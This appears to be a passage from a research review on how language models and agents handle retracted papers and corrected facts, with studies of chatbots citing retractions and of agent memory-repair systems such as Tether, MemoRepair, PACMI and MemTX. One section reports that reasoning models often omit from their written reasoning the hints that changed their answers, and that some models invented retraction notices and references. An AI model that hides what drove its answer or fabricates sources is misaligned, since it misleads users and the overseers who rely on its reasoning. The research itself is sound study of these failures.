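Models handle a correction much better when the prompt marks it clearly. Gracia showed five models the erroneous and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53.4% of the time, little better than chance. Gracia then added dates and labelled one passage as the original and the other as the official correction. With these labels, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B chose correctly 99–100% of the time, while the much smaller Mistral 7B did so 65% of the time.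 This task is easier than the candidate task because the label nearly states the answer and the model doesn't have to redo any reasoning.

### Answering from the weights

A model that cannot search relies on what it learned in training. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online. Journals had retracted 173 of them, and most of the others had a correction, an editor's expression of concern or serious public criticism. They submitted each title and abstract 30 times and asked for a grade on the scale used in Britain's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. ChatGPT gave 73% of the papers an average grade between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading").

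A paper's retraction should matter to anyone grading its quality, even though the prompt did not ask about retractions and the researchers had removed retraction labels from the titles. All but eight of the papers had drawn serious concerns before the model's training data ended, so the model could have learned of them. The researchers also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and these received average grades of 1.01 and 1.13. The model could therefore mark down a notice it was shown, though perhaps only because a notice contains no research to grade.

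Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1.1% called it false. Some of the positive answers may be right, since other studies can support a claim whose original source was retracted. But the model was certainly wrong to endorse a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah, because the only fossil of that species was a forgery. The journal had retracted that paper in 2012. The model's answers were more cautious about public health. Three of the five claims that it doubted in all ten answers concerned COVID-19.

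Asking directly about retraction did not help much. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of them as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). All three identified the same 14 papers, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, so they had learned something about those cases.

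The models rarely called an unretracted paper retracted. Thelwall asked them the same question about 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals and, by accident, three retracted ones. Given only titles and abstracts, they wrongly called a paper retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. Given full texts, they did so 55 times, or 0.11%, although nearly half of the replies gave no usable answer.

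Even so, a warning from such a model is more likely to be wrong than right when retracted papers are scarce. Suppose journals have retracted 20 of 10,000 papers. A model with the average rates for titles and abstracts, 15% for detection and 0.06% for false alarms, would flag three of the 20 retracted papers and about six sound ones. The real balance could be worse, since the 161 retracted papers were famous and a model was most likely to know about them.

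The models often explained a "no" by pointing out that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. They seem to have searched the text they were given without recalling anything about the paper. This fits the result for the three retracted papers in the comparison set, whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models identified them in eight of nine attempts. In most training data the notice and the paper are separate documents, and Thelwall suggests that a model may store what it learned from the notice in a way that the paper's title and abstract do not trigger.

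A model also can't make up for a missing notice by judging the paper itself. When Thelwall asked for "clear errors" in the methods of the comparison papers, Gemma reported them in nearly every paper and GPT OSS in at least 90% of papers from most of the journals. Withdrawing every paper in which a model reports such errors would remove almost the whole literature.

Larger chatbots did better in *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025). Yao, Gu and colleagues took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3 which study had reached each one. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in nearly two-thirds of those. Grok did so in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. Because each question asked for a particular study, a chatbot could correctly name a retracted paper, but it was a mistake to omit the retraction.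 DeepSeek relied on a retracted paper only once, mostly because it invented references in 82 of its answers. None of the three described any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

### Searching the literature

A tool that searches can find a retraction notice that its model never learned. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, made up of the ten most cited on record and five of the most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether a journal had retracted it and why.

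| Tool | Papers with all five answers right, of 15 | Papers included without warning when asked about the topic, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are made for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on their own databases and do not regularly synchronise them with sources that record retractions.

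The scoring may overstate how well all nine tools performed. If a tool failed to find a paper, its topic overview counted as correct. The questions about retraction status covered only retracted papers, so a tool that answered "yes" every time would have lost no marks on them. The last question asked why the journal had retracted the paper, which revealed that the paper had been retracted.

Konradin Metze and colleagues tested for false alarms in a study described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted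 papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes.

The gap between those two rates suggests that the chatbots partly judged papers by their author's reputation. People do something similar when they cite a researcher's earlier work less after a retraction. Caution about Boldt is reasonable, but calling an unretracted paper retracted is a factual error, and acting on that error would be over-retraction.

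Three months later, Metze's team tried seven of the chatbots again. Some now hedged, for example by calling a paper "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedges useless in practice. A short list of papers to check could save time if it contained most of the retracted ones, but these chatbots had missed more than half. Looking up every reference in a register is more reliable, and a program can do it very quickly.

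Search tools also differ in how they handle a retracted paper once they find it. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* describes a comparison of several tools that Aaron Tay, who writes about library technology, made in mid-2025. He first asked about a widely discussed paper on mentoring in science and then about one that a journal had retracted with little publicity.

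| Tool | Well-known retraction | Little-known retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini Deep Research | Warned | Warned |
| Elicit | Warned | Did not find the paper |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | Warned | No warning |
| Undermind | No warning | Warned |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |
| SciSpace and Scite assistant | No warning | Found the paper only with unusual effort |

The two Deep Research tools, which search the open web, found a blog post about the quiet retraction. Ai2 Scholar QA seems to depend on discussion of a study in later papers, which would explain why it missed a retraction that no later paper mentioned. Undermind gave a warning only when the paper's title in its database included "RETRACTED". Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but the comparison shows that the same tool can succeed or fail depending on which record it receives.

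Scopus AI, the assistant for the Scopus database, left out the well-known paper. Filtering keeps a retracted finding out of new answers, but it does not warn anyone who has already used the paper. Tay recommends filtering by default, with an option to show retracted work, clearly marked, to people studying its history. He would have ordinary code add the mark so that a model cannot drop it while writing the answer. Scite assistant and Primo could receive a record correctly flagged as retracted and still summarise the paper without passing on the warning.

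Uploaded files bypass these checks. Tay gave ChatGPT (o3), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page and asked for a summary. None mentioned the retraction. A bold stamp often had no effect unless the user asked about the paper's status. Tay therefore suggests that tools extract the paper's identifier from the file and look it up.

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores may not hold for systems released in late 2026. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, an October 2026 post by McIntosh and Agrawal, provides more recent but much weaker evidence. When they asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it recommended a paper retracted in 2017. It also suggested a paper on the immune system as the "one authoritative citation" to use, though its journal had retracted it in 2024 for falsified data. These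 two examples show that the failure still happens but not how often, and the post does not name the version of ChatGPT.

Repeating such tests on new systems would be easier with a standard score. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes one for AI systems that carry out research:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

If nothing is cited as support, the denominator is 1. A review that supports its claims with 40 papers, one of them retracted and unmarked, scores 0.975. According to the proposal, a system that cites broadly may often score about 0.998 simply because retractions are rare. The score also gives every citation the same weight, so a trial that reverses a medical conclusion counts no more than a passing reference. It does not penalise over-retraction either, so a system that rejects sound papers along with retracted ones can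 still score 1.

### Written reasoning as a record of reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text reliably showed what the answer depended on, it could serve as a justification. A program could then store it with each conclusion and search it whenever a journal retracted a paper.

In the candidate task, models that wrote a brief reason kept the right answer far more often, so the written reason affects the answer. It can also reveal a mistake. Park and colleagues found responses in which candidate S lost priority and the model then compared only the other two, as if S had been disqualified.

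But a justification has to include every premise that mattered, and models often leave some out. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

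Some influences on a model's answer would not occur to anyone as a premise. When Gracia showed models two versions of a legal passage without labels, the four larger models chose whichever came second in 82–95% of cases. They picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. The models replied with just a letter, but a legal argument for their choice would have left out the order of the versions, which usually decided it.

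Even when a model correctly identified a retracted paper in Thelwall's direct test, it often gave the wrong reason for the retraction. Gemma's explanation for the retraction of a superconductivity paper was data fabrication and doubts about whether others could reproduce the results. According to the official notice, the paper had misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. For some sound papers, the models made up entire retraction notices, including a journal and a list of plagiarised works. A stored conclusion based on an invented document is especially hard to repair, because no journal will retract that document.

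Asking a model whether it needs to recheck the evidence is no safer. On the FOLIO and ProofWriter problems, the models in Park and colleagues' study reported less need to recheck when the answer should stay the same than when it should change, but they were wrong more often when it should stay the same.

Suppose the pharmacy stores its agent's reasoning and searches it for the withdrawn dose paper. The search misses every conclusion that the paper influenced without being named. If omissions were as common as with the hints, the search would miss 61–75% of the conclusions the paper influenced. The true figure could be much lower, since an agent that looks up a paper on purpose has a reason to cite it. The search could also flag conclusions that don't depend on the paper, if the reasoning mentions it only in passing.

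The program that runs the model can keep a more reliable record by logging every document it puts into the prompt, whatever the model later writes. Such a log is lineage, so it will list many documents that made no difference to the answer, and it cannot include anything the model learned in training. To narrow the list, the pharmacy could ask the question again without the withdrawn paper and compare the answers.

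A single comparison would not be enough, because answers also vary by chance. When Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT about each of their 61 claims ten times, it called 38 of them true at least once but only 12 every time. The pharmacy would need several runs with the paper and several without it. It should start with the conclusions whose written reasoning mentions the paper, but it still needs to check the others if the paper appears in their logged prompts.

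## Repairing the stored conclusions of AI agents

A prompt log shows what was in an agent's prompt when it answered. An agent with long-term memory also stores its answers and reuses them in later sessions, when the documents behind them are no longer in the prompt. The revoked signing key described earlier is an example from the simulated histories Wang and colleagues used to test what agents do when the basis of a stored conclusion no longer holds.

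The library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which carries a signature made with the key onyx v4. The agent checks all three and passes them. The user mentions 22 sessions later that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that asks the agent to publish the library. The agent runs no new checks and publishes it, along with two other objects whose support has also failed.

An agent of this kind does not read its whole memory. When a request arrives, a program retrieves the records that match it best, about ten in this study, and puts them in the prompt. Compare two memories that are identical except that one also records the revocation. If the request for grouse v2 retrieves the same records from both, and none of them mentions the key, the agent gets the same prompt and makes the same decision. It should hold the library back if the key was revoked and publish it otherwise, so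 its decision is wrong for one of the two memories. A more capable model would do no better, because the difference is not in its prompt. The agent can get both cases right only by running the check again, which is the work the memory was supposed to save.

The main experiment covered 2,903 decisions in 60 simulated worlds, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna both writing the memory and acting on it. With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 55% of the failing objects one step away from the failure, 61% of those two steps away and 71% of those further away. Wang and colleagues also examined the failing objects that the agent had decided on from an outdated pass, without a check. It published 645 of 657 when no retrieved record concerned the failed item, and 199 of 318 when one did. So the agent often failed to connect the notice to the library even when the notice was in view. The agent still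 published 25% of failing dependents when the entire memory was in the prompt for both writing and reading.

### Tether: premises at writing time, withdrawal at reading time

When the agent reaches a verdict, its premises are usually in view, because the user has just pasted them. When the bad news comes, the verdicts that depend on it are long out of view. Tether, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, therefore records the links at the first moment and uses them later:

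1. After each session, a language model writes the new records. For each verdict, it lists the exact versions that the verdict rests on.
2. Before each request, an ordinary program searches the whole memory for doubtful versions. A version is doubtful if its own verdict is "failed" or "unsettled", or if the memory mentions a higher version of the same object.
3. The program follows the links from each stored pass. If they lead to a doubtful version, however many steps away, the agent sees "unsettled" in place of the pass.

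For grouse v2, the links lead through aspen v3 to the revoked key. The agent sees an unsettled verdict, runs the check and holds the library back. Tether is close to Doyle's truth maintenance system, except that a language model extracts the justifications from conversation and Tether has no second phase that looks for other support. The verification tool looks for it instead, so a needless withdrawal leads to one extra check and the conclusion is not lost.

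With Tether, the agent published 4 of 1,364 failing dependents (0.3%), compared with 844 (62%) for separate facts. The table compares Tether with other ways of managing the memory.

| Memory | Failing dependents published | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, discarding all verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
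| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| No memory, checking everything | 0% | 1.00 |

Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are memory systems for agents. A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. When Wang and colleagues told the agent to rely on its memory in a smaller test, it published 37% of failing dependents with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether. Graphiti retires an old fact when a new one contradicts it, but this would not remove "the library passed" after "the key is revoked" is added, because the two statements don't contradict each other.

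Tether unnecessarily withdrew 9.6% of the passes that still held, always because a newer version of something had appeared, which is not evidence against the old one. Passing the check again does not clear this trigger, so the agent repeats the check at every later request. This is tolerable for a quick signature check but would be a poor rule for laboratory tests.

The withdrawal also has to stay out of the stored record. In a variant that saved each withdrawn verdict as "unsettled", the share of failing dependents that were published rose to 2.0%. The model that wrote later records treated those values as if a user had stated them and left more failed items marked as passing.

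### Missing links

In the main experiment, users stated each relation in the same message that asked for the verdict. Real conversations are less orderly, so Wang and colleagues built a version in which users could state the relations in a separate session. The share of failing dependents that were published rose from 0.6% when the relations and the request came together to 9.4% when the relations came first and 22.1% when they came afterwards.

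The cause was almost entirely lost links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing dependents when every link back to the failure was on file, and 40 of 81 when any link was missing. When the relations came first, the writing model recorded all 274 links whose relation it could see among the retrieved records, and none of the 52 whose relation it could not see. When the relations came afterwards, the model had to reopen a verdict that nothing else in the session had changed, and it often did not.

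Missing links do much more harm than surplus ones. Deleting 5% of the links at random raised the rate from 0.3% to 5.8%, and deleting 20% raised it to 21.2%. Adding the same proportions of false links only caused extra checks. A model that writes agent memories should therefore record a premise even when it is unsure whether the conclusion depends on it, just as database provenance tends to include too many links rather than too few.

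The weaker writing model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also failed to record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, and the agent then published 30% of failing dependents even with Tether. Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security notices about software in the Go language. When the user forwarded the notice and asked for a recheck, the agent with Tether published no failing dependents, while the agent with separate facts published 62%. When the user only mentioned the notice, the agent published about two-thirds of the versions it covered, whichever memory the agent had. The notices gave a range of version numbers, and the writing model seldom marked the versions within it as failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should still check everything if its links may be incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

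### MemoRepair: withdraw first, then rebuild a selection

Tether repairs an item only when somebody asks for it. This works for verdicts, which a tool can check again on request. Agents also store summaries, tool results and procedures they have worked out, and these need rebuilding. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds them as soon as a correction arrives.

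MemoRepair first withdraws everything that depends on the faulty item, directly or through other items. It then works out how to rebuild each withdrawn item from what is still valid, for example by rerunning a calculation or rewriting a summary. Items that cannot be rebuilt stay withdrawn. From the rest, it selects the ones worth the effort, rebuilds them in order and restores those that pass a test. Withdrawing items before rebuilding them roughly doubles the repair time, but without this step every affected item would stay in use during the repair.

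To make the selection, the program gives each item a score w − λc, where w is its value, c is the cost of rebuilding it and λ sets how much cost matters. The total score should be as high as possible, and an item may be chosen only if every withdrawn item it needs is chosen too. Suppose the pharmacy's agent has lost three items and λ is 0.3, the setting in the main experiments:

| Item | Needs | Value | Cost | Score |
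|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the drug's properties | Nothing withdrawn | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Reordering procedure | The summary | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Monthly chart | Nothing withdrawn | 1 | 6 | −0.8 |

The summary is not worth rebuilding on its own, but the procedure depends on it, and the two together score 0.9. The agent should rebuild both and leave out the chart.

With thousands of items, trying every combination would take far too long, so MemoRepair treats the problem as a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a start point to each item with a positive score, and from each item with a negative score to an end point. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the size of the item's score. Pipes that cannot be cut run from each item to anything it depends on. The program then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal stops all flow from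 start to end. In the example, water could flow from the start through the procedure and the summary to the end. The summary's pipe has a capacity of 0.5 and the procedure's has a capacity of 1.4, so the program cuts the summary's. The items still connected to the start are the ones to rebuild, here the procedure and the summary.

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, a collection of recorded tool use, and MemoryArena, which has long tasks spread over many sessions. MemoRepair restored 91–94% as many items as rebuilding everything possible, using 57–76% of the resources. But even rebuilding everything possible restored fewer than half of the candidates in every test, and only 5.5% after deletions in MemoryArena, where most dependents needed the deleted item itself. An agent repaired this way therefore loses much of what it knew. Some of the loss is justified, but an item left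 out only because rebuilding it takes too many resources may still be sound.

No outdated item remained in service after these repairs, but this follows from the design rather than the experiment, since the system withdraws everything it has a link to. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did, because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. Clearing the memory also doesn't change a model's weights. When a stored skill was a fine-tuned model, repairing the memory alone raised a measure of forgetting from 8.7% to only 12.5%, compared with 86.4% when the system also ran an unlearning method.

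Withdrawing conclusions without rebuilding them can be worse than doing nothing. Chae and colleagues tested this in simulated histories with two language models. The agents gave 0.71 and 0.65 wrong final answers per history, compared with 0.53 and 0.47 with no repair. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the direction was the same for both models. Many of the withdrawn conclusions were still right, and the agents needed them for later questions.

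Resetting too much is also wasteful when the agent can redo the work. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, calculate the loss for three linked projects. The first can reuse a finished piece of software, the second needs a valid audit receipt, and the third is a release that needs both. The software is finished in half of the possible histories, and the receipt is valid in half, independently. A mistake about either adds 1/4 to the loss, and a mistake about the release adds 1/2. If a notice then invalidates the receipt and the agent ignores it, the expected loss is 1/4. Correcting only the receipt reduces the loss to zero. Resetting both projects also gets the audit and the release right, but it repeats finished software work in half the histories, for an expected loss of 1/8. In this example, resetting both gives only half the benefit of correcting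 the receipt alone. Lin and colleagues therefore judge a repair by three measures together: the remaining error in the task it was meant to fix, the damage to other tasks and the resources it uses.

### PACMI: keeping what used to be true

An outdated record may still correctly answer a question about the past. If a customer has moved from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address should not guide restaurant tips, but it does answer "where did I live last year?" A second study led by Yiqi Wang of the Tether project (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PACMI*) therefore keeps every record and gives it one of four states.

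In the paper's example, an agent plans to book Hotel X, then learns that the hotel is sold out on the date in question. The record that it had rooms becomes "superseded", a claim that rested on this record becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". A similar record that does not depend on the old one stays "active", although a search by meaning would have grouped the two together. The program ranks active records highest and superseded ones lowest when a user asks about the present, but favours historical and superseded ones when the question is about the past.

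The benchmark had 100 cases, each with six old memories, one new fact and three questions. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, and the best alternative, modelled on A-Mem, answered 90%. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact was still true, such as a request for a good restaurant near the old address. PACMI has a separate step that checks for such assumptions, and without it accuracy fell to 83%.

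Following the links made much less difference. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 of 300, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). The step had little chance to matter in this test because the agent saw up to five of only seven stored records, and the new fact was among them 98.7% of the time. In the Tether histories, by contrast, the agent usually did not see the new fact.

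The benchmark's annotators supplied the links, so PACMI did not have to find any. Every case had the same chain of two links, and both dependents were always meant to lose their active state. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether PACMI over-retracts. PACMI's rules suggest that it would, because they set a dependent's state by the type of link without checking whether the dependent has other support.

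The clearest result was on questions about the past. One alternative to PACMI had a language model rewrite outdated memories in place. It identified every directly outdated record, as PACMI did, but answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly because the rewriting had destroyed the old values. If a pharmacy's agent overwrote "40 mg" this way, the pharmacy could no longer find out which orders it had placed while that figure was on record.

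### How much of the record a repair needs

All of these repairs follow recorded links, and the more complete the record, the more work each correction causes. Chae and colleagues asked which links a repair can do without. They separate three sets of conclusions that people easily run together:

- The structural descendants of a faulty fact are all the conclusions that had it as an input, directly or through other conclusions.
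- The update-sensitive descendants are those whose correct answer changes when somebody corrects the fact.
- The stale descendants are those whose stored answer is wrong after the correction.

Suppose the trial's report of a grapefruit interaction is wrong, but the label and the handbook still report one. The pharmacy needs two reports, which the label and the handbook provide, so its conclusion is a structural descendant of the trial but belongs to neither of the other two sets. If only the trial and the label had reported the interaction, the conclusion would belong to all three sets.

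The second and third sets can differ because agents make mistakes. In one of the simulated histories, a project was ready to launch if at least two of four conditions held. Two did, but the agent miscounted and stored "no". Correcting a wrong fact then made a third condition hold. The right answer was "yes" both before and after the correction, so the conclusion was not update-sensitive, but the stored "no" was stale.

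Chae and colleagues' first proposition covers rules in which each input pushes the answer in one direction only, as in "at least two of four". If every stored answer is right and somebody corrects one fact, the repair will reach every conclusion whose correct answer changes, even if it follows links only from inputs that agreed with the conclusion. A "yes" can become a "no" only if at least one input that favoured "yes" changes sides, because an input that was already against can only switch in favour. The same argument applies to the input that changed, and so on back to the corrected fact.

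The second proposition is the guarantee described earlier for certificates, where a certificate is the one sufficient set stored with each conclusion. Unlike the first proposition, it also covers rules in which an input can push the answer either way. If a correction reaches several conclusions, the agent reworks those nearest the corrected fact first, so that later ones build on repaired answers.

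One experiment tested whether a language model would record enough links between memories and conclusions to find the stale conclusions. It used 50 generated histories of a supply-chain assistant. Each history had 24 facts, six of them wrong, and the assistant drew yes-or-no conclusions in chains of up to five steps. Each wrong fact was corrected 20 steps after it appeared. Another model, DeepSeek-flash, listed the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, its links led to only about half of the structural descendants, but they led to 95–100% of the stale ones at every chain length.

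This was possible because only about a quarter of the structural descendants were stale. A comparison with other sets of links shows that it also mattered which half the model kept. The table pools all chain lengths, and each range covers the two models that drew the conclusions.

| Links on record | Stale conclusions reached | Still wrong at the end | Conclusions reworked per history |
|---|---|---|---|
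| Every input | 100% | 0% | 8.2 |
| Inputs the model named | 98–100% | 0–1.2% | 5.9–6.0 |
| Inputs that agreed with the answer | 97–100% | 0–1.8% | 5.7–5.8 |
| Inputs that were each necessary | 83–85% | 14–17% | 3.3 |
| Random, same number as the model named | 66–68% | 21–23% | 6.2–6.3 |

For each conclusion, the random set had exactly as many right and wrong links as the model's own set, so counting links could not distinguish the two sets. But when the agent had reasoned correctly, the model's links contained a certificate more than 99.8% of the time, compared with about 62% for the random links. The links from necessary inputs missed conclusions that had more support than they needed.

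The model's links even let the agent repair the launch decision. When asked what supported the mistaken "no", the model named the two conditions that had failed. One of these rested on the wrong fact, so once the fact was corrected, the links led the agent to the stored answer, and it fixed it. Links chosen to explain the correct "yes" would not have led the agent to that answer.

Chae and colleagues tested a rule, adapted from an earlier repair method for agents, that preserves any conclusion with at least one unaffected input. Each conclusion in their histories had two or four inputs, so one correction always left some input unaffected, and the rule never reworked anything. The rule treats each input as enough to justify the conclusion on its own, which suits two independent reports of the same fact but not a conclusion that needs all its premises.

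An agent can skip more of the lineage when its conclusions have more spare support. On a public set of questions that require looking up several facts in sequence, every link was essential, and the structural and stale sets were nearly identical. With rules in which an input could count for or against a conclusion, following only the links from inputs that agreed with the conclusion reached just 41–42% of stale conclusions, while following the links the model itself chose reached 99–100%.

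Choosing the links can also use more tokens (the word fragments that models process) than it saves. DeepSeek-flash used about 100,000 tokens per history to name the links, and the repairs this avoided would have taken about 2,500 at most. The method is worthwhile only if reworking a conclusion takes a lot of work, as when someone has to repeat a laboratory test.

The corrections in this experiment supplied the true value, which a retraction does not. If the withdrawn paper is outside a conclusion's certificate, the agent doesn't need the true value, because the certificate determines the answer whatever that value is. If the paper is inside the certificate, the agent may be unable to rework the conclusion and should then store it as unsettled. The experiment did not test this case because its histories allowed only yes-or-no answers.

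### Actions that an agent cannot take back

An agent can withdraw a note, but it may already have acted on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, use the example of a support agent that stores "order 841 qualifies for a refund" because a lookup tool returned a wrong result. By the time someone finds the error, the agent has also updated a customer profile and paid the refund. MemTX repairs each kind of dependent differently:

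| Dependent | Repair |
|---|---|
| Another belief | Revoke it for good |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Take it out of use until the agent can rebuild it from surviving sources |
| Action with a reversible tool | Log that somebody has to compensate for it |
| Action with an irreversible tool | Log it as an effect that has escaped |

MemTX retracts too much when applied to beliefs, because it revokes every downstream belief without checking whether it has other support. The pharmacy would lose its kidney warning along with the withdrawn paper, and the agent would have to draw the conclusion again from the manufacturer's label. In the longest chains of a deliberately hard test, MemTX revoked everything it should have but did not always restore a final belief afterwards.

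Because repair comes too late for some actions, MemTX also has a gate that can block irreversible tools such as refunds and outgoing emails. New beliefs start as tentative, and the program checks their evidence, dates and conflicts with other records before accepting them. The gate blocks an irreversible action while any tentative belief is missing from the agent's current view of the memory, even if the agent has just drafted that belief itself. For tasks marked as having outside effects, the gate can also require that view to include at least one fully checked belief. This is a weak guarantee, because the belief need not be related to the action.

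In 24 simulated refund cases, no agent using MemTX took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, whichever of five language models it used. With eight other methods, between 12.5% and 50% of the cases ended in such an action. These runs used only the gate's first condition. In four of the 56 hard cases, the gate was too late because a false tool result led to an irreversible action before the agent had submitted any belief for checking.

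MemTX also depends on agents declaring their sources. In another group of hard cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods failed all of these cases with every model. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, copied the text without naming its source, which left no link for a program to inspect. Later repair misses conclusions drawn from undeclared sources for the same reason.

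If a logged action turns out to rest on an error, MemTX records that a compensating action is due but does not carry it out. Its designers also fix in advance which tools count as reversible. A refund might be easy to cancel for an hour and impossible to cancel after the bank has settled it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not model such changes. If the pharmacy had already handed out 40 mg tablets because of its agent's note, withdrawing the note would prevent further mistakes, but someone would still have to phone the patients.

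## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training documents

An agent's memory can store links between conclusions and their sources, but a model's weights contain none. Data attribution estimates these links by scoring how much each training example contributed to a given output.

Such estimates can start from an output or a document. If a pharmacist sees a model recommend 40 mg, the developer will want to trace backward from that one output to the many documents that influenced it. If a journal retracts the dose paper, the developer will want to trace forward from that one document to the many outputs it affected. Nearly all existing methods are for backward tracing, although a retraction calls for forward tracing because it starts with a known document.

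### The influence function

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the difference without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks and listed finding errors in datasets among their uses.

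Suppose that training chooses the weights θ with the lowest average loss over n examples, and that L(z) is the loss on example z. To remove z gradually, take away a fraction t of its loss, from t = 0 (fully present) to t = 1 (gone). At a minimum the slope is zero, so for every t:

∇(average loss) − (t/n)∇L(z) = 0

As t grows, θ has to move to keep the left side at zero. Differentiating at t = 0 gives H·dθ/dt = (1/n)∇L(z), so the weights start to move at the rate (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z). The influence function assumes that they keep this rate until t = 1. Removing z then changes a measured output f by about

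(1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- f is the output of interest, such as the probability that the model gives to "40 mg". ∇f lists how fast f changes with each weight, and the ᵀ turns that list into a row, so that the product is a single number.
- ∇L(z) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z pushed the weights the other way, so removing z lets them drift back.
- H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the predicted movement larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat and little holds the weights in place.

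The mean of a list of numbers is a model with one weight, θ, which minimises the average of ½(x − θ)². Here ∇L(x) is θ − x, H is 1, and f is θ itself, so ∇f is 1. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. When the 10 is removed, the formula predicts a change of (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2, but the mean falls to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The prediction is too small because the formula divides by five when only four numbers remain. In a list of a million numbers, the difference would be negligible.

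Duplicates make the error worse. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2, and the formula estimates that removing one ten changes the mean by (5.2 − 10)/5 = −0.96, or −1.92 for both. Removing both lowers the mean to 2, a change of −3.2. The estimate is 80% of the true change for one ten but only 60% for the pair, because each ten's estimate is calculated with the other still in the data. Adding up the exact changes from retraining without each ten separately would also underestimate the effect, since removing one ten changes the mean by −1.2, and twice that is only −2.4.

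When many training documents repeat the same wrong dose, testing them one by one may show that each has little effect on the model's answer, even though together they determine it. The same happens with any overdetermined conclusion. Copies and paraphrases of a claim therefore have to be scored as a group, and adding up their individual scores may still understate their combined effect.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of examples from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The summed predictions were usually too small but ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Unlike neural networks, these classifiers have a single best solution, and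 Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples in which the pattern fails. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) improved the predictions for linear models by adding a second-order term in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. In the example with two tens, the next term of the expansion changes the prediction from −1.92 to −2.69.

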